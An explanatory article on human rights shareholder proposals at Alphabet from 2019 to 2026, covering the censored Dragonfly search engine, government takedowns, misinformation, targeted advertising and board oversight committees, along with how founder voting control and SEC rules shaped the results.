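# Human rights shareholder proposals at Alphabet, from censored search in China to cloud data centers in Saudi Arabia

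## How does a human rights proposal reach Alphabet's ballot, and who decides the vote?

Like other US-listed companies, Google's parent company, Alphabet, holds an annual meeting where shareholders elect directors and vote on other business. Since 2019, some investors have used that meeting to raise human rights through shareholder proposals, which are short resolutions that shareholders place on the ballot. These investors have asked for studies of how Google's products affect people's rights (beginning with a censored search engine for China), a board committee on human rights risk, and a report on placing cloud data centers in countries such as Saudi Arabia. The board opposed all of the proposals, and none passed.

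No human rights proposal at Alphabet could have passed against the wishes of Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold more than half of the votes. A result of 15% or 30% at Alphabet is therefore not directly comparable to the same result at a company where each share carries one vote.

### The standards behind the requests

The vocabulary of these proposals comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles do not legally bind companies. Under them, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by business, and companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, even where the local government does not. A company's responsibility covers harm that it causes, contributes to, or is directly linked to through a business relationship. The last case matters for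 a cloud provider with government customers.

To meet the responsibility, a company should carry out human rights due diligence. This means continually assessing its actual and possible effects on people's rights, acting on the findings, tracking whether the response works, and telling outsiders how it is dealing with the harm. A human rights impact assessment examines these effects for a particular product, policy or location. It should draw on human rights expertise and consultation with the people at risk. The Guiding Principles call for enough disclosure to let outsiders judge a company's response, but they do not require it to publish every assessment, so a company and its investors can both cite them and still disagree about what it should disclose to the public.

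Google has also made narrower commitments as a founding member of the Global Network Initiative, which companies, human rights groups, academics and investors set up in 2008. Member companies promise to protect users' free expression and privacy when governments demand that they remove content or hand over data. They also promise to assess the risks to those two rights, for instance before entering a new market, and to let independent assessors review their conduct periodically. Much of what the assessors see stays confidential. The initiative's core commitments don't cover other rights, such as freedom from discrimination.

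### From filing to published result

A proposal gets onto the ballot through Rule 14a-8 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The rule requires a company to print a qualifying proposal in its proxy statement, the document it sends to shareholders before the meeting. The filer, or proponent, must have continuously held at least $2,000 worth of voting stock for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. The SEC adopted these tiers in 2020, replacing a requirement to hold $2,000 worth or 1% of the company's securities for one year. Each person may submit only one proposal per meeting, and the proposal and its supporting argument may not exceed 500 words in total.

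Human rights proposals are almost always worded as requests. State corporate law gives a company's board the power to manage it, and the SEC long ago concluded that a proposal ordering the board to act would generally be improper under that law. *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that proposals other than bylaw amendments must therefore usually be written as recommendations. Alphabet's board could legally ignore even a human rights proposal that won 90% of the vote, though companies can feel pressure to take such votes seriously, as Attanayake notes in *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* (2026).

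A company that wants to leave out a proposal must have a reason, and the rule lists 13 substantive ones, including that the proposal concerns ordinary business or that the company has already substantially done what was proposed. The SEC's treatment of proposals on social issues has changed over time. In 1951 SEC staff decided that Greyhound, the bus company, did not have to print a proposal that it consider ending segregated seating in the South, and in 1952 the SEC added an exclusion for social and political causes to the rule. Human rights proposals at technology companies depend on the SEC's loosening of those limits in the 1970s, after a federal appeals court took up a proposal that Dow Chemical stop making napalm.

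A company may also leave a repeat proposal off the ballot if the latest vote on the subject drew too little support. The minimum is 5% of the votes cast for or against if shareholders have voted on it once in the past five years, 15% if they have voted twice, and 25% if they have voted three or more times.

If the proposal reaches the ballot, the board prints an opposition statement in the same document, explaining why it recommends a vote against the proposal. Proponents can answer with an exempt solicitation, a public letter that urges other shareholders to vote a certain way without collecting their votes. Zevin Asset Management (2026) filed one before Alphabet's June 2026 meeting in support of a proposal on data privacy. If a shareholder signs a proxy card but leaves it blank, the company votes those shares as the board recommends, which gives the board a small advantage. Alphabet announces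 preliminary results at the meeting and files the final count with the SEC within four business days.

### The rule in 2025 and 2026

For decades, a company planning to exclude a proposal asked SEC staff for a no-action letter, an assurance that the staff would not recommend enforcement if the company left the proposal out. The letters were not binding, but in practice they settled most disputes. In February 2025 the staff made exclusion easier when they began judging a social issue by its significance to the particular company instead of to society at large. In October the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, suggested that companies might exclude non-binding proposals altogether as improper under the law of Delaware, where Alphabet is incorporated.

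On November 17, 2025, the SEC staff announced that for the coming season they would answer only requests based on that state-law argument. For other exclusions, they would still issue a letter of no objection if the company stated that it had a reasonable basis. *Shareholder Proposals* (2025) reproduces their explanation, which cited a backlog after the long government shutdown. No company made a request on the state-law ground, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026). With that August 2026 statement, the staff stopped answering requests entirely, but companies must still notify the SEC when they exclude a proposal.

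Alphabet has made little use of this freedom. Glass Lewis, in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), counted one exclusion notice from the company in 2025 and one in 2026. Amazon has used it more, according to the same report. In 2025 the staff accepted only five of Amazon's twelve requests to exclude proposals. In 2026, without staff review, Amazon gave notice that it would exclude seven proposals, and none of them reached a vote.

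On September 16, 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8 and, separately, to end the filing of notices of exempt solicitation. The SEC argues that the rule exceeds its authority and, in its fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), that the rule has held back the development of state law. Without it, what goes on the ballot would depend on state law and each company's governing documents. In *Lobby Day*, an appeal to Congress to oppose the change, McRitchie (2026) objects that boards can often rewrite bylaws without a shareholder vote. He adds that the SEC estimated savings of about $39.6 million a year but assigned no dollar value to any benefit of the rule. Comments closed on November 20, and the rule was still in force at the start of December. Alphabet's deadline for 2027 proposals is December 25, 2026, so proponents have to file without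 knowing whether the rule will stay in force through the season.

Alphabet's 2023 meeting suggests how much support a proposal can lose when it isn't on the printed ballot. One shareholder raised a proposal on executive stock awards at the meeting without having it in the proxy statement. It received 8,959 votes in favor and 12.8 billion against, with no abstentions. Shareholders who voted in advance could not mark a vote for it, and Alphabet's proxy cards let the company's representatives vote as they see fit on business not listed there. The SEC's September proposal would let companies use this discretion in more circumstances, but individual shareholders could opt out.

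### Three classes of shares

Alphabet has three classes of stock. Class A shares trade publicly and carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten votes each, do not trade publicly, and convert to Class A shares when sold. Class C shares trade publicly but carry no vote and do not qualify their owner to file a proposal. Because Alphabet pays employees in Class C stock, it can issue new shares every year without diluting anyone's control.

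Page held 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3% as of April 6, 2026, for a combined 52.7%, according to the ownership table in Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). All directors and executive officers as a group held 54.3%. BlackRock, the largest outside holder in the table, had 2.5%. According to Glass Lewis, the founders own less than 20% of the company's economic value.

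Page and Brin's share of the votes has risen slightly from 51.3% in April 2023. Page owned the same number of Class B shares in 2026 as he did then, and Brin owned fewer, but the total number of votes outstanding has shrunk.

### What counts as passing

A proposal passes at Alphabet if it wins a majority of the voting power that is present at the meeting, in person or by proxy, and entitled to vote on it. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against, because it counts toward the total but not toward the votes in favor. Broker non-votes, which occur when a broker has no instructions from the owner of the shares, do not affect the outcome. The support rate excludes abstentions, so it is slightly higher than the share Alphabet uses to decide whether a proposal has passed.

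The equal-voting proposal, for example, asks Alphabet to move to one vote per share. NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan and Mercy Investment were its lead proponents in 2026. The board replies that the present structure gives the company strategic flexibility and that other safeguards protect shareholders. In 2023, the proposal received 3,942,644,250 votes for and 8,867,098,685 against, or 30.8% support, according to the official count in Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023). That was the highest support for any shareholder proposal that year.

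How did shareholders other than the insiders vote? Alphabet does not publish results by share class, so the answer has to be an estimate. Alphabet's *Notice of 2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2023) lists 780,112,620 Class B and 5,823,120 Class A shares for the directors and executive officers. At ten votes and one vote a share, that makes 7,806,949,320 votes. Suppose the insiders cast every one of them against the proposal. Subtracting them leaves 1,060,149,365 votes against, and independent support comes to

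3,942,644,250 ÷ (3,942,644,250 + 1,060,149,365) = 78.8%.

The result depends on who counts as an insider. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was no longer a director or officer in 2023 but still held 4.2% of the votes, mostly through Class B shares. Other people outside the board held smaller Class B stakes. The table repeats the calculation for wider groups of insiders. It also shows the support rate the proposal would have reached if everyone outside each group who voted for or against it had voted in favor.

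| Holders assumed to vote against | Votes removed | Independent support | Highest possible support rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Directors and executive officers | 7,806,949,320 | 78.8% | 39.1% |
| The same group and Eric Schmidt | 8,423,208,010 | 89.9% | 34.2% |
| All Class B holders | 8,827,020,420 | 99.0% | 31.1% |

The 99.0% figure is hard to believe. It would mean that only about 40 million outside votes opposed ending the dual-class structure, roughly the number cast that year against R. Martin Chávez, the director who drew the least opposition. More likely, some Class B holders outside the board abstained, did not vote or voted in favor. The 78.8% figure depends on weaker assumptions, but it is also too high if any director or officer failed to vote or voted against the board's recommendation. Either way, a large majority of independent shareholders wanted equal voting.

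The last column shows why about 31% is close to the most support a proposal the founders oppose can get in practice. If the other Class B holders vote with the founders, unanimous support from everyone else who voted in 2023 produces 31.1%. The maximum rises if some Class B holders don't vote with the founders or if more Class A holders vote, but even if every Class A share had been voted in favor and every Class B share against, support would have been about 40%.

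The 2026 result was similar. Glass Lewis reports 31.2% support for equal voting, and subtracting the directors' and officers' votes gives independent support of roughly 83%. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis from a securities data vendor, excludes all Class B votes and reports 95.9%.

Founder control also makes it harder to bring a proposal back. The thresholds of 5%, 15% and 25% apply to the whole vote, including the founders' votes. At 2023 turnout, with directors and officers opposed, a proposal needed about 13% of the independent vote to clear the first threshold, 38% to clear the second and 64% to clear the third. If a proposal facing the third threshold won 60% of the independent vote, Alphabet could still drop it the next year.

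Only rates, not vote counts, can be compared across the whole period since 2019, because Alphabet split its stock 20-for-1 in July 2022. The split multiplied the votes of every Class A and Class B holder by 20. A fund that cast 100 million votes at the June 2022 meeting could cast 2 billion a year later without buying any more shares.

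## What did shareholders ask about censored search in China, and about other Google products?

The 2019 proposal on China was about a censored search engine that Google had built as a prototype but never launched. Later proposals about products already in use, including Google Search, YouTube and the advertising business, had support rates roughly five to eleven times as high.

### Dragonfly

Google ran a censored search engine in China from 2006 to 2010. On March 22, 2010, it stopped filtering results and began redirecting visitors to an uncensored site in Hong Kong. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) attributed the change to a cyberattack from China, intrusions into the Gmail accounts of dozens of human rights activists, and new limits on online speech. The Chinese government had told the company that self-censorship was a non-negotiable legal requirement.

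On August 1, 2018, The Intercept reported in *Google Plans to Launch Censored Search Engine in China, Leaked Documents Reveal* (2018) that Google had been working since spring 2017 on a censored search app for China, code-named Dragonfly. Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees had known about it. About 1,400 employees signed a letter of protest, and 14 human rights groups condemned the project.

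Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, testified to the House Judiciary Committee on December 11, 2018. He said several times that there were no plans "right now" to launch search in China, and he acknowledged that more than 100 engineers had worked on a test version, according to Human Rights in China's *“No” to a Google Search Engine with Chinese Characteristics* (2018). He did not rule out a future launch.

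Six days later, The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018) explained why work had stalled. To find out what people in mainland China search for, the engineers had taken queries from 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owns. They looked at the sites Google would return for those queries, checked which ones China's national firewall would block, and compiled a list of thousands to remove from Dragonfly's results. Google's privacy staff learned about the data from the press and confronted the executives in charge. The company then cut off the engineers' access and moved several groups of them to work on other countries.

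### The 2019 proposal

Azzad Asset Management, a faith-based investment firm in Virginia, filed its proposal on December 17, 2018, the day that report appeared. It developed the text with Open MIC, a nonprofit that organizes shareholder campaigns at media and technology companies. Trillium Asset Management co-filed the proposal, and the group managed more than $3 billion in total, according to Open MIC's *Shareholders Tell Google to Prioritize Human Rights and Rethink China Search Product*.

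Their request became Proposal 14 in Alphabet's *Notice of 2019 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2019). The shareholders asked the company to publish a human rights impact assessment of censored Google search in China by October 30, 2019. The company could leave out proprietary or legally privileged information. The shareholders did not ask Google to cancel Dragonfly or to promise to stay out of China.

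The filers began their argument with censorship. Google had publicly stopped filtering search results for the Chinese government in 2010, but was now considering filtering them again. As a member of the Global Network Initiative, it had also promised to carry out due diligence on risks to free expression and privacy.

They also argued that Dragonfly could help the government watch people. If the app tied searches to phone numbers, officials could trace searches on forbidden subjects to the people who made them, who might then face interrogation or detention. The filers pointed to the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority whom the Chinese government reportedly already required to install tracking apps. In the cover letter to its *Shareholder proposal for 2019 annual meeting* (2018), Azzad Asset Management conceded that China would track its people online with or without Google, but was concerned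 that Google's technology could yield information that the government could not get on its own.

This argument only works if the government can get the data, which the reported design made likely. The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) reported that the system would have depended on a Chinese partner company with data centers probably in Beijing or Shanghai. The same article is the source of the filers' third argument, that managers had sidelined an internal privacy review.

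Yonatan Zunger, a senior engineer, had the job of producing that review in 2017. In a report of more than a dozen pages, he and his colleagues concluded that China would expect Google to be part of its system of policing and surveillance, and that the company would find it hard or impossible to refuse government requests or tell users about them. Zunger planned to present the report to Pichai and other senior leaders, but the meeting was postponed repeatedly and then took place without him. He told The Intercept that nobody had notified him and that he thought the exclusion was deliberate. Three current employees, speaking anonymously, supported his account of how the head of Google's China operations had resisted the review. Google declined to answer questions for the article.

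### The board's answer

The board opposed the proposal in four short paragraphs that did not name Dragonfly or respond to the account of the privacy review. It wrote that Google had been open about its wish to serve more users in China. That may be true of the general aim, but Google had kept Dragonfly secret for more than 18 months.

The board's main point was that there were "currently" no plans to launch search in China. This was consistent with Pichai's testimony, which also did not rule out a later launch. According to The Intercept, employees working on Dragonfly had earlier been told to prepare for a launch between January and April 2019. That reported window had closed by the time of the proxy statement on April 30.

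The board also said that no work was under way and that team members had moved to new projects. The reassignments reported in December at least partly support this, but some employees doubted it. In March 2019, Google insiders said they had noticed some 900 changes to Dragonfly's code between December and February, according to TechSpot (2019). Google called this "wholly inaccurate speculation." Code changes can be routine upkeep or cleanup, so even an accurate count would not prove that development had continued.

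The board promised that before launching any new search product, Google would examine the human rights risks and consult its partners in the Global Network Initiative. The proponents replied that this was too late. Open MIC's *Employees and Shareholders Join Forces at Alphabet Annual Meeting* (2019) argued that due diligence belongs in the development phase, and the commentary to the UN Guiding Principles likewise says it should start as early as possible in the development of a new activity. The most dangerous features in Dragonfly's reported design, the link to phone numbers and the servers in mainland China, are the kind that engineers settle long before launch. In July 2018 Google's search chief told the team to have the product ready to be "brought off the shelf and quickly deployed." An assessment at that stage could have stopped the launch, but redesigning the product would have been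 expensive.

Finally, the board repeated Pichai's assurance that if Google resumed the work, it would be transparent and consult widely. The board did not promise to publish an assessment, the proposal's only request.

The board had a reasonable case that an assessment of an abandoned product would be of limited use, because the assessors would have to guess which features a future version might have. But they could have worked from Google's prototype and an internal privacy report, and they could also have examined how the project got so far with so little review. At the June 19 meeting, a Google employee presented the proposal and read from a statement by an anonymous colleague who had grown up in China. The colleague asked the board for a "postmortem," the review that engineers write after a failure.

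Google went slightly further four weeks after the vote, at a Senate hearing on July 16. Senator Josh Hawley asked Karan Bhatia, Google's vice president for government affairs and public policy, whether the company had abandoned Dragonfly. Bhatia replied, "Yes, we have terminated that," according to the transcript in *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019), from Hawley's office.

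This was the first time that Google had publicly used the word "terminated," according to BuzzFeed News' *A Google VP Told The US Senate The Company Has “Terminated” …* (2019). But a spokesperson said that Bhatia's comments did not reflect a new development. When the reporter asked whether the word ruled out a censored search app in the future, the spokesperson did not say that it did, and repeated that Google had no plans to launch search in China and that no work was under way.

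### The vote on China

Proposal 14 received 14,201,226 votes for and 638,898,701 against, with 6,600,787 abstentions, according to Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2019). Its 2.2% support was the third lowest among the 13 shareholder proposals in that year's proxy statement. Another proposal linked to Dragonfly, from the activist group SumOfUs, received 0.5%. SumOfUs cited the project in asking the board to consider alternatives to Alphabet's corporate structure, according to the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility's *Shareholders to Present Slate of Proposals at 6/19 Annual Meeting of Alphabet* (2019).

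Founder control cannot explain such a low figure, because most outside shareholders who voted against the board on equal voting rights sided with it on China. The equal voting proposal, which the founders also opposed, received 198,006,368 votes at the same meeting. Even if every vote for the China proposal and every abstention on it came from supporters of equal voting, the other 177,204,355 votes for equal voting, or 89%, must have gone against the China proposal.

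The official count does not include investors' reasons for the low support. The most likely explanation is that the company had said by June 2019 that the project was over, so investors may have seen little value in a study of it. The low figure also suggests that the largest proxy advisers, the firms that recommend votes to institutional investors, did not back the proposal. Both points are inferences, not reasons that investors gave.

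The result also meant that Alphabet could have kept a similar proposal off the ballot for the next three years. In 2019, companies could exclude a proposal that had come to a vote once in the previous five years and received less than 3% support. The threshold is now 5%.

### Requests about products in use

After 2019, shareholders asked about products and policies that were already affecting users.

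| Year | Subject of the request | Support rate |
|---|---|---:|
| 2019 | Censored search in China | 2.2% |
| 2020 | Government takedown requests | 11.4% |
| 2022 | Misinformation and disinformation | about 23% |
| 2023 | Targeted advertising | 18.0% |
| 2024 | Targeted advertising | about 18.6% |
| 2025 | Targeted advertising | about 14.3% |

The 2020 proposal was the closest in subject to the one on China. Shareholders asked the board to report on whether Google could publish a yearly list, by jurisdiction, of the sites and search terms that it blocks or demotes at governments' request. Their main example was Russia, whose government had made 175 requests to remove banned sites from search results, covering more than 160,000 web addresses. About 80% of the requests led to removals.

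Alphabet answered in its 2020 proxy statement that it already published enough. Its Transparency Report gives the number of government requests every six months by country, product and reason. Google also sends removal requests to Lumen, a public database then based at Harvard, and links to them from search results where the law allows.

Lumen partly meets the request, because it shows what Google was asked to remove and not only how often. But the proponents cited an expert opinion by the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 that Russian law barred search engines from disclosing information about certain removal requests. The disclosure shareholders wanted may therefore be hardest to get in the countries where they have most reason to want it. A feasibility report could have shown where such laws apply.

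The takedown proposal received 72,012,185 votes for and 557,546,479 against, according to Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2020). Its support rate was five times that of the China proposal a year earlier, although both were about censorship on behalf of governments. Support for equal shareholder voting comes almost entirely from outside shareholders, so comparing each proposal with the equal voting proposal from the same year roughly adjusts for founder control. The China proposal received one vote for every 14 cast for equal voting in 2019, and the takedown proposal received one for every three in 2020.

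The contrast fits the idea that investors care more about products in use, but it does not prove it. The takedown proposal asked for a feasibility study, a milder request than a published impact assessment, and investors' views may have changed between the two meetings. Comparing proposals from the 2019 meeting alone rules out a change in views over time. That year, a proposal for a report on how Google polices harmful content on YouTube and its other platforms received 6.9%. This was three times the support for the China proposal, but the gap is much smaller than the later results suggest.

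### Misinformation

In 2022 a group led by the Sustainability Group of Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge, NEI Investments and Robeco asked for a human rights impact assessment of Google's policies on misinformation and disinformation. An outside firm would judge whether the policies worked, and the company would publish a summary. The filers acknowledged that Google had already commissioned an assessment of one narrow product, a tool that recognizes celebrities' faces, but argued that this fell short of the UN Guiding Principles for a company with so much influence over what people read and watch.

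The board replied that its existing practices "exceed the proponent's request." In the 2022 proxy statement, Alphabet cited its human rights program, its rules for YouTube and the about 3.1 billion ads it had blocked or removed in a year. It also cited an independent review for the Global Network Initiative, which had found that Google was making good-faith efforts to carry out the initiative's principles.

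This evidence does not answer the shareholders' question. The number of blocked ads does not show how many harmful ones got through, and the initiative's principles cover free expression and privacy, not the harm that false information does to other rights. The proposal received 23.09% of the vote, according to PRI's *Misinformation and Disinformation at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a page from an investor network that tracks shareholder proposals. That is the highest figure in the table.

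Shareholders raised the subject again in 2026, when they proposed an assessment of AI-generated misinformation, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Alphabet Inc*. The proposal failed, as did the year's nine other shareholder proposals.

### Targeted advertising

Google uses automated systems to choose many of the ads people see, based on data about them. In 2022 the United Church of Canada Pension Plan and CommonSpirit Health asked for an impact assessment of Federated Learning of Cohorts, one such technology, which grouped people by their web browsing. They withdrew the proposal after Google replaced the technology. The Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE), which represents the pension plan, describes this in its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2025) and says that, to its knowledge, Google never carried out the assessment.

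In 2023, the two investors made a broader request for a published assessment of all of Google's targeted advertising policies and practices. They and others repeated it in 2024 and 2025. Part of their case was the size of Alphabet's advertising business, which brought in more than $264 billion in 2024, over three-quarters of the company's revenue. They also argued that automated targeting can discriminate by race and expose private information.

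In 2025 the board mainly argued that the company's human rights and privacy programs, publisher policies, AI principles and legal compliance work already addressed these concerns, and that Google had long prohibited personalized ads based on sensitive categories. In response, SHARE cited two press investigations. In February 2025 *Wired* found that a Google marketing platform let companies target devices using lists of people believed to have chronic illnesses or financial trouble. In August 2024 the *Financial Times* found that Google had targeted ads at YouTube users aged 13 to 17, against its own rules. The company then investigated and canceled the campaign. These cases show that a written policy doesn't guarantee compliance, though two cases are too few to show how often the rules fail. An independent assessment could have tested how well the policies work.

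In 2023 the proposal received 2,281,438,520 votes for and 10,380,637,459 against. SHARE estimates support among Class A shareholders at 47.3% that year and 48.1% in 2024. Removing the directors' and officers' votes from the 2023 count, as in the equal-voting example, gives 47.0% support among outside shareholders. Alphabet declined to meet the proponents about the proposal in 2023 and 2024. It declined again in December 2024, after more than 30 institutional investors had joined the proponents in a letter calling for the assessment.

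By 2025 the group had grown from two filers to eleven, including several European pension investors. *Proxy Paper* (2025), from the proxy adviser Glass Lewis, recommended voting for the proposal because an independent review of human rights in advertising "could benefit shareholders." Support nevertheless fell to about 14.3%, with 1.78 billion votes for and 10.69 billion against in TechGraph's rounded count.

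Support for equal voting was almost the same in 2025 (30.7%) as in 2023 (30.8%), so the founders' votes do not explain the drop in support for the advertising proposal. Some outside shareholders must have stopped supporting it while still backing equal voting. After the 2025 vote, Alphabet could keep the proposal off the next ballot, because shareholders had voted on it three times in five years and the latest support was below the 25% that the rule requires after a third vote. No proposal for an assessment of targeted advertising appeared on the 2026 ballot.

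## Who on Alphabet's board should be responsible for human rights risk?

Some investors looked beyond individual products and asked which of Alphabet's directors were responsible for noticing a problem like Dragonfly. Boards do much of their work through committees, each with a charter that sets out what it must oversee. Between 2019 and 2026, shareholders proposed a new committee, a director with human rights expertise, a review of an existing committee, and new charter wording on AI.

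Alphabet added civil and human rights to a committee's charter in November 2020, five months after the most popular of these proposals came to a vote, and removed them in October 2025.

### The 2019 proposal

In 2019 shareholders asked for a Societal Risk Oversight Committee of independent directors, which would assess how Alphabet's products might affect society and advise on strategic decisions. The investment adviser Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge argued for the committee in its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2019).

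Its best example was an outside council on AI ethics that Google announced in March 2019 and disbanded less than two weeks later, after an outcry over the council's members. Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge also argued that Google's internal review bodies each dealt with particular technologies or subsidiaries, and that investors could not tell whether these bodies' concerns ever reached the board. Google's AI Principles, published in 2018, did not appear to cover Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company.

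The filers took no position on any specific ethical question and wanted only to ensure that the board considered them. But "societal risk" has no agreed definition, so it would have been hard to judge whether the committee was doing its job. The proposal received 57,757,560 votes for and 598,089,219 against, or 8.8% support, according to Alphabet.

### Proposal 7 in 2020

The 2020 version replaced societal risk with human rights, which gave the committee an external standard, the UN Guiding Principles. The new Human Rights Risk Oversight Committee would again consist of independent directors with relevant experience. They would review how Alphabet managed its products' effects on human rights, monitor whether the company met its international responsibilities, and offer guidance on strategy. The filers let the board decide whether to appoint an advisory body of outside experts, publish a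 charter, or issue periodic reports.

The proposed committee's review was to go "above and beyond legal and regulatory matters." A committee that checked only for legal compliance could have approved Dragonfly, because the censored search engine would have been built to comply with Chinese law. The requirement for independent directors would have kept Page, Brin and Pichai off the committee, because Alphabet does not count them as independent.

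The proposal had four lead filers: Hermes Investment Management in the UK (now Federated Hermes), Robeco in the Netherlands, NEI Investments in Canada, and Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge in the United States. Co-filers included Aviva Investors, AXA Investment Managers and the Church Commissioners for England. In November 2019, more than 80 institutional investors, which together managed or advised on nearly $10 trillion, had written privately to Alphabet to ask for a dialogue. Alphabet refused, according to the filers' letter to shareholders, *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2020). The filers added that Alphabet had cut its quarterly investor calls on environmental, social and governance issues from an hour to 30 minutes, and that the latest call had no live questions.

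### Would a new committee duplicate existing ones?

The board answered in its proxy statement, Alphabet (2020), that the directors already did this work. It said senior managers updated the board every quarter on human rights issues at Google. The Audit Committee had considered harmful content, privacy and the company's investments in affordable housing, and the compensation committee had considered pay equity. The board argued that a separate committee would duplicate these efforts "with no incremental benefit."

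The board also pointed to Google's AI Principles, under which the company would not build AI whose purpose violated widely accepted human rights principles. Google reviewed new projects against the AI Principles, and an impact assessment had helped shape its celebrity recognition tool.

The filers replied to the board's statement point by point. They noted that its account of human rights commitments began with "Across Google," not "Across Alphabet." The policies it cited did not bind Waymo or the health companies Verily and Calico, and the board did not point to any human rights policy that covered the whole company. The gap was small in financial terms, since Google brings in nearly all of Alphabet's revenue, but medical data and self-driving cars carry serious risks of their own.

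Their second objection was that nobody had clear responsibility. The board had shown that directors heard about human rights, but it hadn't shown who decided when an issue was serious enough to reach them or who had to act on it. The filers considered quarterly updates too passive. They also doubted that the Audit Committee had the time or expertise to add human rights to its financial work. They named Microsoft, Intel, Unilever and Nestlé as companies where responsibility was clear.

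The filers had the better argument on this point. An audit committee that has "considered" privacy and affordable housing may have discussed each of them only once. Unless the committee has a written mandate, shareholders cannot tell whether it is required to review these issues regularly or just discusses them occasionally.

The board's argument about duplication was stronger than the filers acknowledged, though. The filers said the existing directors lacked human rights experience, but a new committee would have drawn its members from the same board. Unless Alphabet also recruited new directors or used the optional outside advisers, the committee could have consisted of the same directors the filers considered inexperienced.

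### The 2020 vote

Proposal 7 received 102,370,946 votes for and 527,163,729 against, according to Alphabet. Its 16.3% support was the third highest among that year's ten shareholder proposals, behind two about shareholders' voting rights. It received about half as many votes in favor as the equal voting proposal. In 2019, the proposal for a societal risk committee had received less than a third as many as that year's equal voting proposal.

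EOS's *Alphabet* (2020), a case study from the Hermes group's shareholder engagement business, puts support for the proposal at roughly 45% of independent votes. The published figures are consistent with this. Alphabet had about 764 million votes outstanding, and EOS estimates that directors and executive officers controlled 53% of them, or about 405 million. If they cast all of these against the proposal, independent shareholders cast about 102 million votes for it and 122 million against, or 45.6% support.

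EOS adds that independent support exceeds 50% if Eric Schmidt's shares are also left out. That figure also assumes that Schmidt, who had left the board, voted against the proposal. On either estimate, outside shareholders were close to evenly split.

### The charter change of November 2020

In November 2020 Alphabet turned its Audit Committee into an Audit and Compliance Committee and expanded its charter to cover civil and human rights, data privacy and sustainability. EOS described this as "closer to meeting our request."

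The change addressed the complaint that no committee had a written mandate. The filers did not get a separate committee, and EOS reported no new advisory body or requirement for human rights expertise. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (2023) reproduces the wording in force in 2023, which listed "civil and human rights" as one of ten kinds of risk, between compliance and sustainability.

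The timing and subject of the change are consistent with the proposal having caused it, and almost half of Alphabet's outside shareholders had just voted against the board, which gave it a reason to respond. But EOS did not say that the vote caused the change, even though it had a strong incentive to claim credit. EOS also reported changes that Proposal 7 had not requested, including a review of each committee's chair every three years and a commitment to consider director candidates of different genders and ethnic backgrounds. These changes suggest that Alphabet was revising its governance more broadly. The proposal may have led Alphabet to include human rights in those revisions, but the evidence does not establish this.

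### Expertise and performance

At the same 2020 meeting, other shareholders asked the board to nominate at least one independent director widely recognized as an expert in human or civil rights. They cited hate speech on YouTube and a record $170 million fine over children's privacy. The board replied that its directors were already qualified to deal with these subjects and that it considered many kinds of experience when choosing candidates, but it did not name a director with a background in human rights.

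This proposal received 56,739,398 votes for and 573,507,854 against, or 9.0% support. At least 45.6 million of the votes for the human rights committee therefore came from shareholders who did not support the expert proposal. Perhaps they saw a committee as a normal way to organize a board but did not want to reserve a seat for one specialty. Shareholders proposed a human rights expert again in 2021, without success.

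In 2023 shareholders asked for a review of whether the Audit and Compliance Committee was doing what its charter required, with a public report by September 1, 2024. The supporting statement, which the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2023) published, suggested remedies including training for directors, more frequent meetings, a way for employees to report concerns anonymously to the board, and moving some risks to a separate committee. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility reports that the proposal received 8.40% of the vote.

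The request was a sensible follow-up, since a charter shows what directors are supposed to oversee but not how much time they spend on it. It was also harder to win support for, because shareholders in 2023 had to persuade others that a committee with a mandate was failing, whereas those in 2020 could point to a missing mandate.

Early the next year, some investors turned their attention to AI. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *AI Principles and Board Oversight* (2024) acknowledges that the charter covered civil and human rights but argues that AI had become important enough to need its own mention.

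### What happened to the wording in October 2025

On October 22, 2025, Alphabet divided the Audit Committee's work in two, revising that committee's charter and adopting one for a new Risk and Compliance Committee. SHARE, the Canadian investor group behind the targeted advertising proposals, said the company had removed civil and human rights in the process.

The current charters confirm this. Neither Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter* nor the charter in Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee* mentions civil or human rights.

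| Committee | Risks named in its charter | Civil and human rights named? |
|---|---|---|
| Audit and Compliance Committee (2023 wording) | Civil and human rights, competition, data privacy and security, sustainability, and six broader kinds such as legal and financial risk | Yes |
| Audit Committee (since October 2025) | Financial matters, operations and infrastructure | No |
| Risk and Compliance Committee (since October 2025) | Legal, policy, reputational, operational | No |

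The proponents got one detail wrong when they wrote in their 2026 proposal that Alphabet had amended both charters to remove human rights. The Risk and Compliance Committee's charter was new, so it had no earlier wording to remove.

The new committee came out of a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf. The shareholders accused the board of allowing anticompetitive conduct in search, advertising and the Google Play app store. According to SHARE, Alphabet settled in 2025, agreeing to spend $500 million over ten years and reorganize its compliance oversight, which included dividing responsibilities between the two committees. Other companies have set up similar committees under legal pressure. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Is Rethinking Board Risk Oversight* cites McKesson, which faced scrutiny over opioids, and Athira Pharma, which was settling allegations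 of research misconduct.

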